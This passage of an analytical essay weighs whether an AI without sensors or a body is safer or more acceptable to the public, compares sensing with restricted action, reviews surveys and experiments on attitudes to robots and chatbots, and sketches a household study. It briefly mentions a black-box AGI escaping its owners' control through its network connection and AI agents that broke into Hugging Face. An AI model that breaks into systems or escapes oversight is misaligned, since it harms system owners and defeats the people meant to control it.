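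A forged video can deceive a system just as a false message can, and a system that gives too much weight to its own camera may be harder to correct. Models still misread some writing in pictures.

The risk of physical harm comes mainly from strength and movement. A robot that can tighten a nut can also crush a finger, and it would be more dangerous without a camera because it couldn't stop when a child reached under the sink. An adviser that can see and hear but not move could prevent harm too. It might notice water running towards an electrical socket, or hear that the man has hurt himself, even if he didn't mention it. It could also check whether its advice had worked without waiting for him to complain.

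A system with a network connection could also gain these abilities by using other people's devices. Anthropic has started a preview of a shared standard for AI agents that operate physical devices, beginning with research laboratories and advanced manufacturers. The standard is meant to make this use safe, but it would also remove much of the separation from the physical world that makes a black-box AGI seem harmless.

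### Missing sensors or restricted action?

Sensing and acting are separate abilities. One system could have cameras and microphones but only be able to answer questions, while another could have no sensors but be able to act freely on the internet.

| Possible benefit | Sensors, but only answers questions | No sensors, but acts freely online |
|---|---|---|
| Can't injure anyone directly | Yes | Not if it can reach a connected machine |
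| Can't break into other computers | Yes | No |
| Gathers little about bystanders | No | Only if it stays out of other people's files and cameras |
| Is of little use for surveillance or choosing targets | No | Partly, since it can still search written records |
| Leaves a record that people can read | Yes, for its answers | Yes, but there may be far too much to read |
| Can't talk people into things | No | No |
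| Can check physical claims for itself | Yes | Only through other people's devices |

An AI that can see but not act is safer against break-ins, physical accidents and loss of control because its actions are restricted. Removing its sensors would add almost no protection against these risks. It would protect bystanders' privacy and make the system less useful for surveillance and weapons, but it would also leave the system dependent on what people tell it. For an owner worried about losing control of a black-box AGI, its network connection and permissions therefore matter more than whether it has a camera. For a system in someone's bedroom, the camera may well matter more because of privacy.

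## Would the public accept an AI without sensors more readily?

A man with a leaking tap might describe the problem in a chat window but hesitate to let a machine with cameras and arms work under his sink. If most people feel this way, a program without sensors will seem less threatening than a machine that watches and moves. Building the program first would give the public time to adjust before robots arrive.

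A rival view is that people may find a program in a distant data centre more disturbing than a robot if the program also knows a great deal about them. They can see a robot, watch what it does and keep out of its way, but they can't watch the program.

Ella Glikson and Anita Woolley's 2020 review of research on trust in AI partly supports each view. They compared robots with virtual agents, such as chatbots, and with embedded AI, which works unseen inside something else, such as a search engine. Trust in robots tended to start low and rise with experience, whereas trust in virtual and embedded AI more often started high and fell. People would therefore trust a program without a body more readily at first, but they might not grow more comfortable with it. The pattern is rough, because some of the studies treated liking a system as the same as trusting it, and all of them predate ChatGPT.

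### Robots at home and in shops

In 2018 the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, surveyed 2,021 adult internet users. Futurism's *Poll Shows Americans Shun Physical Robots But Welcome Smart Home Assistants* reports that 61% felt uncomfortable with robots in their homes and 16% felt comfortable. The article contrasts this with the popularity of smart speakers and appliances. The contrast fits the idea that people object to robots' bodies, but it compares survey answers about robots with purchases of other devices. Some of the 61% might still buy a robot if it could do household chores.

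Opinion is more evenly split in newer surveys. In Germany, 48% of people are open to a humanoid robot at home and 47% are against it, according to a survey by the industry association Bitkom reported in Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Roboter im Haushalt*. In the United States, the consultancy Altman Solon surveyed about 1,000 consumers and found that half would feel comfortable with an advanced humanoid at home and 65% were interested in owning an advanced home robot, according to Consulting.us' *Consumers interested in home robots, but not willing to pay up yet* (2025). But YouGov's *Two in five Americans are interested in having a household robot* found that only 38% were interested, ranging from 52% of adults under 35 to 26% of those 55 and over. Since similar questions produced such different results, a gap of a few points between a robot survey and a chatbot survey would mean very little.

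Some of the objections are about bodies. Altman Solon's respondents worried mainly about physical danger and intimidation, and preferred soft-looking models to tall ones like Tesla's Optimus. Over half of the Germans feared losing control of their own homes to humanoids. Yet only about a third wanted to live in a house run entirely by AI, fewer than were open to having a humanoid. This slightly supports the rival view, although wanting to live in such a house is a stronger commitment than being open to a humanoid's help.

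People's distance from a robot may also affect whether they accept it. *Americans worry robots will take jobs, but not theirs* (Capelouto, 2026) reports a YouGov survey for the advisory firm Breakwater Strategy, in which most Americans would be comfortable with robots in a grocery store's stock room or loading dock. Customers rarely go to either place, so this is weak evidence of how they would feel if a robot served them in person.

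The robot's task may matter more to the public than its body. In 2012, 61% of people in the UK wanted to ban robots from caring for children, elderly people and disabled people, while only 11% wanted to ban them from domestic work, according to Robohub's *What does the UK public think about robots?* Hale (2026), in *People are warming up to robots at work*, similarly reports growing support for robots in workplaces but little trust in them as carers. People react to software in much the same way. Americans are comfortable with AI that proofreads or searches the web, but less so with AI that diagnoses illnesses, does their taxes or drives their taxis, according to CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do*. They are wary of AI both for driving, which needs sensors, and for taxes, which don't, so they seem to be reacting to the harm a mistake could do them.

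### A computer that feels hungry

In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, until they look almost human and suddenly become unnerving. He called this drop in appeal the uncanny valley. Bitkom's survey gives some support for the idea, since 46% of respondents agreed that the more humanlike a robot is, the creepier they find it. A program without a body should avoid this problem because it has no face that could look almost human.

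Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, found that the public might not accept an AI without sensors more readily. They suspected that a humanlike face disturbs people because it suggests that the machine can feel. In their first experiment, people watched a 12-second video of a robot called Kaspar, filmed either from behind, showing its wiring, or from the front, showing its face. They then rated how uneasy, unnerved and "creeped out" they felt, from 1 to 5. The average was 1.32 for the wiring and 1.77 for the face. People who saw the face were also more inclined to think that Kaspar could feel pain and fear.

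The second experiment had no robot at all. Forty-five people, with an average age of 19, read about a supercomputer. The description came in three versions:

| What people read about the computer | Average unease (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| It is like a normal computer, but much more powerful | 1.22 |
| It can plan ahead, control itself and act independently | 1.36 |
| It can feel some form of hunger, fear and other emotions | 3.27 |

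Telling people that the computer had feelings raised their unease by about 2 points, compared with less than half a point for Kaspar's face. The groups were tiny, and nobody had to meet the computer or judge whether it had feelings. Still, the difference is very large, and Gray and Wegner thought a chatbot that conveyed emotions might have the same effect.

This suggests that what an AI without sensors writes about itself affects public acceptance more than its lack of a face. A program that tells the man with the tap that it is frightened could unsettle him more than a robot arm would. In the middle row, a computer that plans and acts on its own bothered people hardly more than an ordinary one, yet planning and acting made the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face dangerous, so people may readily accept a system for reasons that have little to do with how safe it is.

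### Cameras and microphones without a body

Sensors alone don't prevent people from letting a machine into their homes. Millions of people have bought smart speakers, which have no limbs but do have a microphone that stays on to detect a wake word. Bitkom found that over half of Germans now use some kind of smart-home device, up from 46% in 2024.

Smart glasses had a rougher start than smart speakers. Google began selling Glass, a pair of spectacles with a camera and a tiny display, to early users in 2013. Some bars banned it, and Google stopped selling it to consumers in 2015. The high price and shortage of uses were also problems, but many of the complaints came from people who were not wearing the glasses. Unlike someone who buys a speaker and chooses to have its microphone in the room, these people had not agreed to the camera. A survey of owners alone would miss their objection.

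Drones combine a camera with the ability to follow people. In a 2014 survey of 27,801 Europeans, 66% considered civilian drones a threat to privacy, although 57% thought they were an efficient way to deliver goods, according to Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU, but declining* (2015). The privacy question didn't distinguish concern about the camera from concern about the drone flying.

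A system can also learn private things without a camera. *Mind reading machines* observes that AI increasingly evaluates people's emotions, and that earlier research on machines with minds doesn't show how people respond to machines that read their emotions. A text-only program could detect some emotions from the way a person types. If people object mainly to machines knowing them too well, leaving out the camera would only partly reassure them.

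### Attachment through text

People have confided in text-only programs since the 1960s. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA (1966) had no senses and almost no understanding of what people typed, but it turned their words into questions, as a psychotherapist might. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room so that she could continue in private.

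Today's chatbots are far more convincing than earlier ones. In YouGov's *AI Usage* survey (2026) of 1,082 US citizens, 25% thought they could always or usually tell text by a person from text by an AI, compared with 35% for video. These figures measure confidence rather than ability, but they suggest that text reveals less than video about who or what produced it.

*Pew research americans want ai out of their personal lives* reports that only 18% of Americans thought AI should play any part in dating and matchmaking, and that harm to relationships was among their main worries. Gray and Wegner's result suggests that people would also be averse to a chatbot that seems to have feelings, yet ELIZA's users were drawn in. Perhaps people recoil from a description of a machine with feelings but respond differently when the machine seems interested in them. A chatbot that people accept easily could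 therefore cause its own problem. The Decoder reports that Blaine Fisher of Tulane University worries that some people will retreat into virtual worlds with AI characters and stop wanting to leave home.

### Do people get used to it?

The best long-running evidence comes from Eurobarometer, the European Union's series of opinion surveys. Gnambs and Appel, in *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, analysed 80,396 responses from 27 countries. The scores below run from 0 to 9, with higher scores meaning more favourable views.

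| Attitude towards | 2012 | 2014 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots in general | 6.20 | 6.01 | 5.79 |
| A robot that assists you at work | 5.09 | 5.00 | 4.17 |
| A robot that operates on you | 2.90 | 2.99 | 3.19 |
| A robot that helps elderly or infirm people | not asked | 3.44 | 3.34 |
| Travelling in a driverless car | not asked | 2.71 | 2.87 |

People were least comfortable with surgery and driverless cars, where a machine could kill them, but those scores rose slightly. The big fall was in comfort with robots at work. Fear of physical harm may explain why some scores were always low, but it doesn't explain that fall, which seems more likely to come from worry about jobs.

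Gnambs and Appel suggest that people see the attractions of a technology while it is distant and more of its drawbacks as it gets closer. If they are right, a few years with an AI without sensors might not prepare anyone for robots, because robots would still seem distant until they were about to arrive.

Personal experience does go with warmer feelings. In the 2014 survey, 82% of people who had used a robot had a positive view of robots, compared with 60% of those who had not. Enthusiasts may simply be likelier to use robots. And as use rose from one in eight people in 2012 to one in seven in 2014, the overall share with a positive view fell from 70% to 64%. Even if every user in 2012 had been positive, at least

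(70 − 12.5) / 0.875 ≈ 66%

of non-users must have been positive too, so opinion among people without experience fell by about 6 points or more. A slow rollout may win over its users while everyone else turns against it.

The decline may have stopped since then. Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), based on interviews with 26,415 people in 2024, found that 62% had a positive view of robots and AI at work, one point more than before. But the question covers robots and AI together, so the result can't show whether people prefer AI without a body.

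Chatbots are the nearest thing to a trial of building an AI without sensors first. Many accept pictures and speech, but people mostly use them through text on a screen. More Americans now use chatbots, but few expect AI to benefit society. The share of American adults who use them rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, according to *Polls* (2026), which reposts a summary of a Pew Research Center survey. Only 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society, while 40% expected a negative one. In Pew's earlier surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life had already risen from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023.

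### What people object to

In *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Pew Research Center asked which technology first came to mind when people thought about AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, while only 8% mentioned robots and science fiction. So the pessimism in Pew's results is probably not mainly a fear of robots.

Job losses are an obvious reason to oppose AI, and an AI without a body would threaten office jobs first. Gnambs and Appel found that office workers viewed robots slightly more favourably than manual workers did, but that small difference could reverse if chat programs replaced office workers. In the 2024 Eurobarometer survey, 66% thought that robots and AI would destroy more jobs than they created. In the same survey, 78% were concerned about software that automatically fires people, which needs no camera, compared with 63% for software that monitors workers.

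Other objections have even less to do with senses. *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (Weimer, 2026) cites an Economist/YouGov poll of 1,604 citizens, which found that three-quarters of Americans think AI can't make ethical decisions. Pew's respondents also feared that AI would make people worse at thinking creatively. Opponents of data centres would object to their electricity use whether or not the AI had sensors, and a black-box AGI with a network connection could still escape its owners' control. Leaving out the body and the sensors would remove the fear of injury and some of the worry about privacy, but most of these objections would remain.

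### The same AI with and without a camera

None of these surveys and experiments compared people's reactions to the same AI with and without sensors. They compared robots with other robots, or one use of AI with another, so differences in ability, price and purpose are mixed up with the effect of having sensors.

A better experiment would give households the same assistant for three months in one of four forms:

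| | No camera or microphone | Camera and microphone |
|---|---|---|
| No body | A chat window | A chat window and a small sensor on a shelf |
| Body | A desktop robot that points and nods but takes only typed questions | The same robot, able to see and hear |

A camera would also make the assistant more useful, and people might accept it for that reason alone. The study should therefore include some tasks where sight makes no difference, such as drafting a letter. The researchers should record whether people leave the assistant on and whether they cover the camera, along with their questionnaire answers. They should also ask visitors what they think, since visitors never agreed to take part.

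To test whether starting without sensors helps people adjust, the experiment needs a fifth group that gets no assistant for the first three months. Everyone would then get the offer of a robot that can see and hear. If living with a program in a box prepares people for robots, households that had the chat window should accept this offer more often than households that had nothing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% at the usual threshold for significance, each group would need about

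(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384 households

or roughly 1,900 for all five groups. That is a lot of robots. Pictures are much cheaper, and Radka, Layne and Cakmak, in *Attitudes towards Humanoid Robots for In-Home Assistance*, used images of imaginary humanoids at work in the home to question 76 people. Pictures could reveal a first reaction to a camera or a body, but only a longer trial could show whether trust in the chat window wears off while trust in the robot grows.
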